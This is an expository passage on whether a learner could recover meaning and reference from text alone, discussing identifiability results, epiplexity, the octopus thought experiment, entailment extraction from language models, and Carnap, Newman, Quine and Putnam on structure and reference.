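We can see the difference between a settled and an unsettled question in a problem small enough to solve by listing every possibility. Xu and Guan (2026), in *SILICA*, constructed thousands of such problems. In each there are 256 possible languages, which differ in eight features with two options each. For instance, the nouns "helu" and "vuga" mean fox and owl, but it may be either way round, and sentences may begin with the subject or with the verb. A stated rule links some of the features and excludes half of the languages. Three dictionary entries then exclude more:

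| Evidence so far | Languages left | "Helu" means fox / owl | Subject first / verb first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 128 / 128 | 128 / 128 |
| The rule linking the features | 128 | 64 / 64 | 80 / 48 |
| "Pudo" means red | 64 | 40 / 24 | 24 / 40 |
| "Levu" means see | 32 | 24 / 8 | 8 / 24 |
| "Reze" means dog | 16 | 16 / 0 | 8 / 8 |

No dictionary entry mentions foxes, but "helu" means fox in all 16 remaining languages, because the rule determines its meaning from the other three words. Word order is still completely uncertain. Before the last entry, the odds were 3 to 1 in favour of the verb coming first, so that entry increased the uncertainty. Evidence reduces uncertainty on average, but a particular piece of evidence can increase it.

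Xu and Guan prove that no learner can do better. At least one of the remaining languages puts the subject first, and at least one puts the verb first. The learner receives the same evidence from either, so it must give the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for one of them. The proof assumes that the true language is one of the 256. The astronomers would have no list known to contain the true language, and they could keep adding candidates to theirs indefinitely.

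The correct response is therefore to answer the question about "helu" and decline the one about word order. Xu and Guan gave 1,536 questions of both kinds to eight language models with up to 32 billion parameters, and told them not to write out their reasoning. For every model, the share of open questions it answered was within less than 2 percentage points of the share of settled ones. Qwen2.5-7B answered everything, while Qwen2.5-32B declined nearly everything.

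A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, did better when it could reason in writing, using more than 5,000 tokens per question. It answered settled questions 43 percentage points more often than open ones, and 88 per cent of its answers to the settled ones were correct. Without written reasoning, it lost this ability entirely. Even with written reasoning, it got all eight linked questions right in only 11 of 192 groups. A short conventional program solved every problem from the same prompts, so the prompts contained enough information. Xu and Guan did not test the strongest models of late 2026.

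### Information that takes too long to extract

Encryption is an extreme case of information that is present but out of reach. If somebody encrypts an English text with a 256-bit key, an ideal learner with unlimited computing power could try all 2^256 keys. English carries about 1 bit per character out of a possible 4.8, so a wrong key has only about a 2^−3.8n chance of turning n characters into plausible English. After about 70 characters, probably only the right key still gives a readable text. For the ideal learner, a long encrypted text therefore carries practically the same information about the world as the original. But a computer that tried a billion billion keys per second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all, so real learners get nothing from the text unless the cipher has a weakness.

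Shannon's entropy does not capture this difference. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that does. It uses the shortest encoding of the data that consists of a description of a model followed by the data encoded with that model, with a limit on how much computing the model may do. The length of the model's description is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with those resources can extract. The rest of the encoding is what remains unpredictable to that learner.

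One can roughly estimate epiplexity by training a model, plotting how many bits it uses to encode each new token, and measuring the area between the curve and its final level. If the curve falls steadily from 6 bits to 4 over the first million tokens and then stays at 4, that area is ½ × 2 × 1,000,000, so the model has extracted about a million bits of structure. For an encrypted text the curve never falls, and epiplexity is close to zero even though every token is hard to predict. A single sentence repeated endlessly also has low epiplexity, because there is little to learn.

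Epiplexity can increase through calculation alone. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that was given only the rules of its games and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. In principle the rules determine which moves are good, so a learner with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from practice. They also discuss Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off, producing patterns that move and collide. An unlimited learner could simulate every square, but a limited one does better to learn about the moving patterns. An astronomer who inferred storms and harvests from Alienese texts, but couldn't simulate the planet's air molecule by molecule, would be like the limited learner.

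This is all consistent with the data processing inequality, which does not depend on computing power. No amount of calculation can reveal the crater on the distant moon. Finzi and colleagues emphasise that high epiplexity does not mean the structure is useful for a particular question.

### The third frame of a falling apple

In his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky made a famous claim about how little data an ideal learner would need. In the story, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that people on Earth record at about one bit per second. After a month and a half they have 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid, and a new grid arrives every ten years. Physicists find that the grids depict objects in a five-dimensional space, and work out much of its physics from a handful of images.

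Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used observations very inefficiently. He claims in a story that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. His reasons are that the laws of physics are fairly simple and that the mathematician Riemann had developed the necessary geometry before Einstein needed it. Each new bit can rule out up to half of the remaining hypotheses, weighted by their probability, so a few million bits could in principle narrow them down a great deal.

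titotal, a computational physicist, published a detailed reply in 2023. A webcam can show that apples accelerate downwards, but not that masses attract each other. Two apples dropped side by side fall in parallel and don't visibly approach each other. The gravitational force between them is a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. To explain the fall by Newton's law, the learner would have to suppose that an enormous unseen mass lies outside the picture. It is simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. titotal also revealed that the pictures of an apple and of grass in the essay were computer graphics, from programs that contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's.

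The difference between Newton's theory and Einstein's is smaller still. Near a planet its relative size is roughly GM/rc², where G is the gravitational constant, M the planet's mass, r the distance from its centre and c the speed of light. At the Earth's surface,

GM/rc² ≈ (3.99 × 10¹⁴) / (6.37 × 10⁶ × 8.99 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or 7 parts in 10 billion. At 30 frames per second, three frames cover a fifteenth of a second, in which an apple dropped from rest falls about 2.2 centimetres. The correction to that distance is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, less than the width of an atom. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the pixel is about 65 million times too coarse. Averaging many falls would reduce independent errors, but it would take about 4 × 10¹⁵ measurements, and a slightly heavier Earth in Newton's theory would fit the result just as well.

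So the frames would barely change the odds that the prior had set between the two theories. Whether Yudkowsky's claim is right therefore depends on what "under consideration" means. Solomonoff's learner gives some weight to every computable theory before it sees any data, so it considers general relativity before the first frame. A superintelligence might also come up with the theory because of its mathematical elegance. titotal takes the passage to make the stronger claim that the frames would make Newton's theory probable and Einstein's reasonably likely. The calculation counts against that claim, at least for Einstein's theory. Physicists confirmed general relativity with observations in which its effects are large enough to measure, such as the turning of Mercury's orbit, which exceeds Newton's prediction by about 43 arcseconds per century. Centuries of Alienese observing logs might contain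 something similar, and researchers have already tested language models on orbits and on relativity.

Another objection concerns the length of the hypotheses. To predict pixels, a theory of physics needs bridge rules, which state that a camera with a certain lens stands on a planet and that something red and round is falling in front of it. These rules may take many more bits than the laws. A learner that prefers short programs might then choose clumsier laws with simpler bridge rules, such as a law that a red disc moves down a flat picture at increasing speed.

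Defenders of Yudkowsky's claim reply that the bridge rules might fit into a megabyte, which is 8 million bits, while three uncompressed high-definition frames contain about 150 million. But most of those bits are repetition or noise, and neither side has calculated how many provide evidence about the laws. The bridge rules for the Alienese corpus would probably be much longer than those for a camera, because they would have to describe a language and the habits of its writers.

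### Two attempts at decoding a message

Yudkowsky's story led to a practical test in 2022. *Contest*, a post on LessWrong, gave readers a binary file, supposedly from a friend at NASA. They had two weeks to describe the process that had produced it, but needed only two days. Some noticed that every eighth byte took one of only a few values, which suggested blocks of eight bytes. Others read each block as a number in the standard format of human-made computers and got 2,095 numbers between −4 and 4.2, starting with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5.

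A solver noticed that some numbers were half of an earlier one (the fourth, 0.65, is half of the first) and that others came in pairs of opposite sign, such as −1.15 and 1.15, and worked out the rule from these patterns. The program starts with a list of the first three numbers and works along it, looking at two neighbours, x and y, at each step. If neither has an absolute value above 2, it adds xy + 1, x − y and y − x to the end of the list and moves on two places. Otherwise it adds x/2 and moves on one. The solver's version of this program, about a dozen lines long, reproduced the file exactly.

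The solvers recovered everything there was to find, since no world lay behind the numbers. The familiar number format also helped them considerably, as did having every number the process produced, without gaps or noise. A harder puzzle, *Challenge*, soon followed. Its program was about as short but took nearly ten minutes to run, and its designer expected nobody to find it. By May 2024 no solution had appeared under the post. A short description can be very hard to find, even when a preference for short programs would favour it.

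The other trial used a message with content. In May 2023 a European Space Agency (ESA) spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a simulated alien signal to Earth for *A Sign in Space*, a project by the artist Daniela de Paulis. According to ESA's *To Mars and back*, a community of 5,000 people extracted the message from the raw radio data within ten days. It was a picture of white dots on black, which they named the starmap. They proposed hundreds of interpretations, but another year passed before Ken Chaffin, a retired software developer, and his daughter Keli decoded it.

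The Chaffins treated the picture as the starting state of a simple simulation. The SETI Institute explains that its header contained instructions to divide the grid into two-by-two blocks of squares and rotate every block with exactly one dot. After 6,625 steps the dots briefly formed diagrams of five amino acids. DePaulis reports in *A Sign in Space Message Decoded* that clusters of 1, 6, 7 and 8 dots represented hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen by their atomic numbers. Ken Chaffin and a chemist friend recognised the diagrams at once. They knew the same chemistry as the senders, and even the same way of drawing molecules, which real aliens might not share.

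The designers confirmed that the amino acids were the intended message, according to KTVZ, but the community hasn't agreed on what they stand for. The picture could be a greeting, a recipe or a warning. This is weak evidence that an alien message would remain a mystery, because the designers deliberately left the meaning open, so there was no answer to find. The solvers also had only one picture and no other messages from the same senders to compare it with.

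## Whether meaning can be learned from form alone

The Chaffins could read the starmap because they had learned chemistry elsewhere. Some linguists and philosophers think that every reader needs outside help of this kind, and that nobody could learn what a language means from any amount of its form alone. If they are right, a program trained only on Alienese might predict the next sentence very well without understanding any of the language.

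### The octopus on the cable

The best-known recent argument for this view comes from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). In their story, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself, pretending to be B.

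Small talk goes well because the replies only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it can't build a catapult or try one out. It may notice that A used to write about mangos and nails in a similar way, and that B often answered "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may be satisfied, but Bender and Koller say this is only because A supplies all of the reply's meaning. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus's response would reveal that it isn't B, if A survived long enough to notice.

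Bender and Koller used the bear emergency as a prompt for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which responded, "You're not going to get away with this!" GPT-2 also failed at simple arithmetic, and they suggested that any model trained purely on text would too. That prediction failed in 2020, the year they published it. Julian Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen gave some of their prompts to GPT-3, another model trained on text alone, and that it got the arithmetic right and, with some coaxing, gave reasonable advice about bears.

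Michael doesn't think the advice proves much, since GPT-3 had almost certainly been trained on something like it. But the octopus story was meant to show what is missing from the octopus's input, as Bender explained during the debate, and not to be a test for machines to pass. The claim is that some sufficiently sensitive test would expose a learner that has seen only form. No number of successes can refute this, because the next test might always be the one that exposes the learner. A particular model's failures also do little to support the claim.

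The octopus thought experiment draws on two older ones. One is John Searle's Chinese room (1980), in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules and consulting a library of Chinese books. To people outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but Searle held that nothing in it does, even if the answers are perfect. Bender and Koller, by contrast, expect the octopus's answers to go wrong eventually.

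Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem (1990) is closer to their argument. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find that each definition leads only to more words that need definitions. Harnad concluded that at least some words need grounding, a connection to things that does not run only through other words. People who decipher ancient scripts seem to manage without it, but Harnad pointed out that they already have a first language and experience of the world. The astronomers also have both, unlike a program trained only on Alienese, which has neither.

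### The premise that carries the conclusion

Bender and Koller's argument has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic forms and something outside language, namely what speakers intend to communicate.
2. A model that learns only by predicting text receives only forms.
3. Forms alone do not provide enough of a signal to learn that relation.

Bender and Koller conclude that a model trained only on form can't learn meaning. They present their definition of meaning as a working definition, and nobody disputes that such a model receives only form, so their conclusion rests on the claim that form provides too little signal. This claim doesn't follow from the fact that the things people write about are not in their texts. A reader can calculate the length of the moon's orbit from a tide table, even though the moon isn't in the table. What people mean affects what they write,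 so the mutual information between meanings and texts is greater than zero. Neither the definition nor the octopus story establishes whether this information is enough to work out the meanings.

Bender and Koller also appeal to how children learn. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and infants picked up the sounds of Mandarin from a person who interacted with them but not from television or radio. This is good evidence that children need interaction, but weaker evidence about learning from form alone, because the children watching television had pictures as well as speech and still didn't learn. It also doesn't show what a learner could work out from far more text than a child hears.

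Michael replies that we often learn about things we never observe, and extends the octopus story to illustrate this. From the messages alone, the octopus works out where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, without knowing what "light", "warm" or "saturated" refers to. It then follows the cable ashore and asks A to demonstrate the ends of each scale. Now it can use "lavender" correctly, although nobody has ever shown it anything lavender. Michael says it learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land". If so, it had already learned something about meaning from form and needed only a few links to the world to use it. Bender agreed during the debate that such links, combined with the structure of language, could in principle take a learner a long way.

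Michael also finds some support for Bender and Koller in the fact that text records what people say, which only partly overlaps with the truth. A learner that can only observe may mistake a habit of the writers for a fact about the world, much as the clerks' stretched sounding lines would make the harbour seem shallower than it is.

### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the definition of meaning instead. They object that Bender and Koller assume, without showing it, that reference is the key to meaning. In one of their examples, a country could make its postage stamps out of clear glass, or so small that nobody could see them, and intelligent ants might use scents as stamps. We would accept all of these as stamps although we had never thought of them before, so we can know the word without knowing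 everything it refers to. Knowing the word is roughly knowing that people pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered.

On this view, the meaning of a concept lies mainly in its role among other concepts. For example, few people can say what force or mass ultimately is, but people can understand from the equation f = ma how force, mass and acceleration depend on one another.

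People use these relations when they write, so text contains traces of them. Piantadosi and Hill compare recovering them to building a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. They also cite a theorem that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a many-dimensional system by following a single measurement over time. Text might be a similarly narrow record of human thought. They offer this only as an analogy, and nobody has shown that people writing letters meet the theorem's conditions.

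Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, without claiming that it never matters. They accept that the octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like. The astronomers might care a great deal about reference. They could learn from market ledgers that a certain Alienese word names a fruit that costs more in spring and spoils within a week, but still couldn't pick the fruit out of a basket.

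In a 2022 survey cited by *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the specialists in language processing thought that text alone could give a model more than a trivial understanding of language. They may not all have meant the same thing by "understanding". Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes five positions, which differ partly on whether models have inferential semantics (what follows from what) or referential semantics.

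Another objection is that words have meaning only if whoever produces them has the right intentions. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues on these grounds that language models' sentences mean nothing, and rejects the reply that conceptual roles are enough to give them meaning. But it grants that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from those sentences. The writers of Alienese had intentions, so the objection gives no reason to think their texts are meaningless. Even if a program means nothing by its translations, the astronomers might still be able to use them to find out what the writers meant.

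Bender and Koller discuss programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated examples. They say that if such programs became as accurate as those trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They answer that accurate translation would then turn out not to require understanding. Somebody who wanted to know what was in the Alienese corpus could accept that answer and still be satisfied with the translation.

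### Two libraries

In *Thought experiment in the National Library of Thailand* (2023), Bender put a human reader in the octopus's position. She asks whether you could learn to read Thai if you were alone in the library with unlimited time and plenty to eat, but without any books that contain pictures or non-Thai writing. This rules out the illustrated encyclopedia that people tend to suggest finding. They also suggest finding a translation of a book they already know, but recognising it would mean using knowledge of the story from outside the library. Bender concludes that you couldn't get started without some way to relate the texts to something outside language.

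Douglas Hofstadter had argued in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a message can carry its meaning to any sufficiently intelligent reader. Hofstadter distinguishes three layers of a message:

- The frame message is the fact that it is a message at all, which a reader can tell from its general structure.
- The outer message is the information about how to decode it, which a reader has to find in the patterns of the symbols.
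- The inner message is what the sender wanted to communicate.

If you find a sealed bottle on a beach with a dry sheet of paper inside, the seal and the paper provide the frame message. If you recognise the characters as Japanese, you have understood the outer message, even if you can't read a word of the inner one. The sender can't help by enclosing decoding instructions, because you would have to decode those too, so you must work out the decoding method yourself.

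Hofstadter considers the objection that readers may supply the meaning of a text themselves, just as a jukebox already contains the songs that its buttons select. He answers that if intelligent beings everywhere would extract the same meaning from a message, it is reasonable to treat the meaning as part of the message. This argument works better for some messages than for others. A distant civilisation might discover the patterns in a recording of Bach, but it could make little of John Cage's piece for twelve radios without knowing the musical history that Cage was reacting to.

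How might readers find the outer message of an entire library? A commenter on LessWrong proposed an answer in a discussion under Benzon's post *The issue of meaning in large language models (LLMs)*. The scholars in this case are people from another civilisation who receive millions of English books without pictures. Thousands of them work on the books for years:

1. They notice that the text consists of a few dozen symbols, that spaces divide it into units, and that the unit after a full stop begins with a larger version of its usual first symbol.
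2. They group units that occur in similar surroundings. This gives them something like nouns and verbs, though they don't yet know which group is which.
3. They work out the numerals from page numbers, then recognise lists of primes and other mathematics. The text around these gives them words such as "number", "odd" and "even".
4. They recognise formulas from physics, such as inverse-square laws, and guess nearby words such as "planet", "star" and "year".
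5. They work outwards from there. Discussions of the planet's year lead to "summer" and "winter", equations for vibration lead to "sound" and perhaps "ear", and accounts of the spectrum lead to colour words.

After that, more and more sentences consist mostly of known words, and every correct guess makes the next one easier. The commenter compares the work to Redactle, a game that hides all but the most common words of a Wikipedia article. With practice, the commenter could find the title in about 80 per cent of games without guessing any other word first. The scholars' task is far harder, because Redactle players already know English. Some things might remain impossible to work out. Without diagrams, for example, the scholars might swap left and right throughout, unless they found a discussion of the weak nuclear force, which distinguishes a process from its mirror image.

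The other side of the exchange objected that this was mostly hand-waving. Nobody has tried the procedure on this scale, and a wrong guess about a physics book could look right for a long time. But the proposal does suggest that the reader in Thailand could start with an arithmetic book printed in Thai numerals, which the reader could follow without pictures or foreign writing. The reader would recognise the sums using knowledge from outside the library, so Bender is right that the reader would not be learning from form alone. However, this knowledge is very general, and nobody has to tell the reader what any Thai word stands for. A program trained only on Thai would have to learn arithmetic as well as the words for it, starting from whatever assumptions its designers had built in.

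### When assertions settle what means the same

Computer code makes the dispute more precise. Bender and Koller imagine a model that trains on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but never sees a program run. They argue that it couldn't learn what the programs do. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes unit tests, short programs that check other programs. A test might assert that a function applied to 3 gives 9, and since programmers generally want their tests to pass, most such assertions are true. Bender and Koller accepted this but replied that a developer would have to equip the model to recognise and interpret tests. Michael thinks the model could learn this just by predicting text, because the best way to predict how such an assertion ends is to work out the function's value.

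Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how much an ideal learner could learn from assertions. Their learner can pick any two expressions and any context, and ask whether the two have the same value there. It can ask any finite number of these questions. From the answers, it must build a representation of each expression, and the representations must be enough to determine whether two expressions mean the same in any given context where both can occur.

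The learner can always succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. To represent an expression, it goes through all possible strings of symbols in a fixed order, shortest first, until it finds one with the same value, and records that string's position. In a language of sums, the strings begin 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The learner stops at the ninth string, "8", for both "2+6" and "3+5", and at the tenth, "9", for "4+5". It can then tell that "2+6" and "3+5" mean the same and that "4+5" means something else, without needing to know that any of them is a number.

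In most languages, however, the value of an expression can depend on the context. A variable in a program can stand for 2 in one place and 7 in another, and "she" can refer to different people. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages in which this dependence makes success impossible. Each language has a symbol M with its own fixed value, which is either a whole number or infinity. Its programs check whether some number n is less than M, and the learner has to judge which values of n make this check mean the same as "True".

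Suppose the learner asks about 5, 80 and 1,000, and the answer is yes each time. M could be infinite or 1,001. Both languages fit these answers, but at n = 1,001 the check is true if M is infinite and false if M is 1,001. Asking about 1,001 doesn't help, because M could then be 1,002. Wherever the learner stops, two languages remain that it can't tell apart, much as Gold's learner could never be sure how many times "very" may come before "cold".

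This rules out only a guarantee that covers every number. If n never exceeds a million, about 20 questions are enough, since each one can halve the remaining range. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claims about natural language, although they expect it to be harder than code. Their proof also requires the learner to make no mistakes, whereas the astronomers could tolerate some. The astronomers' bigger problem would be that they couldn't ask questions, because a corpus contains only the equalities that somebody had a reason to state.

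### Reading entailment off a language model

Ordinary writing contains few explicit equalities, but it may contain indirect evidence of entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is true, as "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved that, under certain assumptions about how writers choose their sentences, someone who knew the exact probability of every text could work out which sentences entail which.

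In the simplest version, writers choose at random among the sentences they believe, and may repeat themselves. A sentence x then entails y exactly when the text "x y" is as probable as "x x". Take a language with only three sentences, "I have no cats", "I have a cat" and "I have two cats", and 1,200 people who each write two sentences. A third of them have no cats, a third have one and a third have two. Those with two cats can truthfully write either of the sentences that mention having cats, so on average they divide equally among four texts:

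| Text | Writers with one cat | Writers with two cats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have two cats. I have a cat. | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| I have two cats. I have two cats. | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| I have a cat. I have two cats. | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| I have a cat. I have a cat. | 400 | 100 | 500 |

"I have a cat" follows "I have two cats" as often as "I have two cats" follows itself, so having two cats entails having one. Having one cat doesn't entail having two, because "I have two cats" follows "I have a cat" 100 times, while "I have a cat" follows itself 500 times. A learner could work this out from the totals alone, without knowing what a cat is. But the totals would be the same if the sentences were about boats. The learner can tell that one sentence is true in only some of the situations in which another is true, but not what those situations are.

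People don't really write like this, because they avoid telling readers what they already know. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen therefore also consider writers who follow Grice's principles, and who prefer sentences that are informative and short. After writing x, such a writer chooses y with probability

p(y | x, w) ∝ exp(α I(y | x; w) − c(y)).

Here w is what the writer believes, I is how much y tells a reader who has already read x, c is the cost of writing y, and α is the weight the writer gives to being informative. A sentence that x entails tells the reader nothing new, so writing it is as pointless as writing the same sentence twice. They prove that for these writers, x entails y exactly when

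p(x, y) / p(x, end) = p(y, y) / p(y, end),

where "end" means that the text stops there.

Suppose that for every 1,000 texts that stop after "I have a cat", one repeats the sentence. If, for every 1,000 texts that stop after "I have two cats", one continues with "I have a cat", the ratios match and the test indicates that "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". Now suppose that for every 1,000 texts that stop after "I have two cats", 300 continue with "One is orange", but for every 1,000 that stop after "One is orange", only one repeats it. The ratios are 0.3 and 0.001, so "I have two cats" doesn't entail "One is orange".

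Counting sentences in a real corpus would let a learner test only short sentences. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimate that testing four-word sentences would take about 10 billion sentences, roughly what GPT-3 trained on, and that testing ten-word sentences would take about 10 million times as many. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the test also requires the probability that somebody writes the same sentence twice in a row. Such repetition is so rare that estimating it wrongly barely affects the model's training loss.

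They tried the test on an artificial language with seven utterances and three possible states of the world, using up to 10 million texts from simulated writers. On average, entailed pairs scored much closer to the predicted value than other pairs did. A simple model, which predicted each utterance from the previous two, separated entailed pairs from the others better than raw counts of whole texts did.

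Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, then applied the test to real language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using pairs of English sentences already marked as entailed or not. The models' probabilities distinguished entailed pairs from the others well above chance, though far from perfectly. On the general collections of sentences, models that predicted text better also tended to distinguish the pairs better. In a model that the researchers followed through training, this ability increased sharply after about a billion tokens. But on the general collections, entailed sentences were more likely to follow than the theory predicted, and they scored higher than sentences that weren't entailed, which reversed the test's original direction. The original direction held for some narrower kinds of sentence, such as those that depend on "and"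 and "or".

The likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than the theory allows. In six collections of text, Merrill, Wu and colleagues found that between 0.24 and 1.88 per cent of the sentences they examined followed logically from the five before them. By their reasoning, a writer who always avoided redundancy would produce such a sentence at most about once in 22,000 (a probability of e⁻¹⁰). They suspect that explanations account for some of the repetition. For example, a writer may say that the harbour is frozen and that no ship can enter a frozen harbour, then add that no ship can enter, although the reader could have worked that out.

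The researchers discovered that the test was backwards by checking it against English sentence pairs with known answers. The astronomers would have no such pairs in Alienese at first. They might find some in its mathematics, where they could check for themselves which statements follow from others. But mathematicians spell out their conclusions more than most people do, so the direction of the test might be different for proofs than for ordinary writing such as letters.

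## Whether structure alone settles what words refer to

Suppose the astronomers have learned every relation among the Alienese words. They know how probable every text is, which sentences follow from which, and which words can replace one another. To learn what the words refer to, they would still have to match this pattern of relations with things on the planet. If the pattern fits those things in only one way, they might find the match by reasoning alone.

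### A railway map without names

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that relations alone could often identify things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aufbau*, a guide to Carnap's 1928 book *The Logical Structure of the World*, quotes his best-known example, a map of the railways of Eurasia with a point for every station and a line for every connection, but no names and no scale. To find out which station each point represents, someone who can inspect the real railways starts with the points where the most lines meet. If twenty points have eight lines each, they count the stations along each line to the next such point. Two points will hardly ever have the same eight numbers, but if they do, the person compares the neighbouring junctions as well.

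We can see this work on a railway with seven stations, where three lines of different lengths leave a junction, J:

- J – A
- J – B – C
- J – D – E – F

J is the only station with three connections. A, C and F are at the ends of lines, and they are one, two and three stops from J. B lies between J and C, and D and E lie between J and F, with D nearer J. Anyone comparing the map with the real railway can therefore match all seven stations.

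Now suppose F closes. J and A are still easy to find, but B–C and D–E are now lines of equal length. If we swap B with D and C with E, every connection stays the same, so the map fits the railway in two ways. With a ring of four stations, the map fits in eight ways and no station can be identified.

Carnap's remedy was to add other relations. A road from C to A, for instance, would distinguish C from E. Carnap held that science could not distinguish two places if they remained alike in every relation known to any science. You might be in one of them, but somebody just like you could be in the other, also thinking "I am here and not there".

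Some things the astronomers want to identify are like the seven-station railway. The rows of the periodic table have 2, 8, 8, 18, 18, 32 and 32 elements, and each element combines with others in its own way, so an Alienese word for carbon would be hard to mistake for the word for another element. Left and right are more like the two equal lines, which are harder to tell apart by structure.

### Newman's objection

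Carnap's traveller knows more than the structure of the map. They can look at the real railways and know that the lines stand for track. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we have no such help with the world outside our own experience, and that its structure is all we can know about it. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out a problem with this view the following year.

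Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, first defines sameness of structure. Suppose we draw a dot for each person in a group and join the dots of those who know each other. The dots are nothing like the people, but the two systems have the same structure because we can pair each person with a dot so that two people know each other exactly when their dots are joined.

We can label any seven pebbles J and A to F, in any order, and call two pebbles "linked" if the railway directly connects the stations with those letters. The pebbles, related in this way, have exactly the structure of the railway. We could do the same with seven kings or seven numbers. So if somebody tells us only that seven things stand in *some* relation with this structure, we learn nothing about them except that there are seven. Similarly, if the astronomers knew only that some relations on the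 planet have the structure of Alienese, they would know only that the planet contains enough things to form that structure.

"Linked" seems illegitimate as a relation because it is just a list of pairs. Newman therefore considers a defence that admits only real relations, which involve more than being on a list. But these are also easy to produce. If four things are named a, α, β and γ, then the first has a name from a different alphabet than each of the others, which is a real but trivial relation. A defender could insist on important relations instead, but we can't judge a relation's importance if we know only which things it connects.

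Newman concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, such as the relation between events that happen next to each other. Carnap had also seen a version of the problem, and tried to exclude contrived relations by allowing only "founded" ones, meaning natural relations that somebody could experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this did not let him describe the world in purely logical terms, because "founded" is not a term of logic.

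The astronomers know many relations from home, such as one atom being heavier than another, so they aren't in the position Russell described. If they knew that an Alienese word meant "heavier than", they could use it as Carnap's traveller uses the railway lines. But they would have to guess this from the word's pattern of use. Newman's argument guarantees that other relations fit the same pattern, so their guess depends on assuming that the aliens would not have written about those.

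### Rabbits and cherries

The philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that even an observer on the spot could exclude all the alternatives. Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagines a linguist among people whose language nobody has ever translated. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A rabbit runs past and somebody says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit".
2. To test the guess, the linguist says "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes when people agree. They agree when there is a rabbit.
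3. But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing at one means pointing at all of them.
4. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "the same". A rival who thinks that "gavagai" means a rabbit part can translate the local expression for "the same as" as "part of the same animal as", and every answer will still make sense.
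5. The two linguists could therefore complete translations that fit everything people say or would say, yet disagree about what the words refer to.

Quine thought there was no further fact that would make one of the linguists right. On this view, astronomers who can't tell whether an Alienese word refers to moons or to stages of moons are not missing any fact about its meaning. They would have more rival translations than the linguists, however, because they have only the texts, whereas the linguists can also see the rabbit.

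Sometimes the rest of a language rules out a rival translation. Quine later discussed Japanese phrases such as the one for "five oxen", which contain a number, a small word used in counting animals, and a noun. The small word could belong with the number, in which case the noun means "ox", or with the noun, which would then mean something like "cattle", as in "five head of cattle". Abbott and Hauser (1995) reply in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics* that other Japanese sentences group the small word with the number, which settles the question if the meaning of a phrase depends on how its parts combine. That counts against reinterpreting one kind of phrase, but Quine's rival linguist changes the translations of many words at once.

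Hilary Putnam found a general recipe for adjusting all of them. Suppose Alienese has names for a moon, a sea and a ship, a word "orim" for pulling and a word "velt" for carrying. The moon pulls the sea, and the sea carries the ship. Now replace the moon with the sea, the sea with the ship and the ship with the moon, wherever they occur:

| Word | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
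|---|---|---|
| Tolu | the moon | the sea |
| Reva | the sea | the ship |
| Kesh | the ship | the moon |
| orim | holds between the moon and the sea | holds between the sea and the ship |
| velt | holds between the sea and the ship | holds between the ship and the moon |

"Tolu orim Reva" is true on the ordinary interpretation because the moon pulls the sea. It is also true on the permuted one because the two names now refer to the sea and the ship, and "orim" now holds between them. "Tolu velt Kesh" is false on both.

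The method works for any number of things. Let π be a permutation, which sends each thing to a thing so that every thing is reached exactly once. A name that referred to x now refers to π(x), and a relation word that held between x and y now holds between π(x) and π(y). Every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Longer sentences do too, because "and" and "not" depend only on whether the parts are true, and "every" and "some" still range over the same things.

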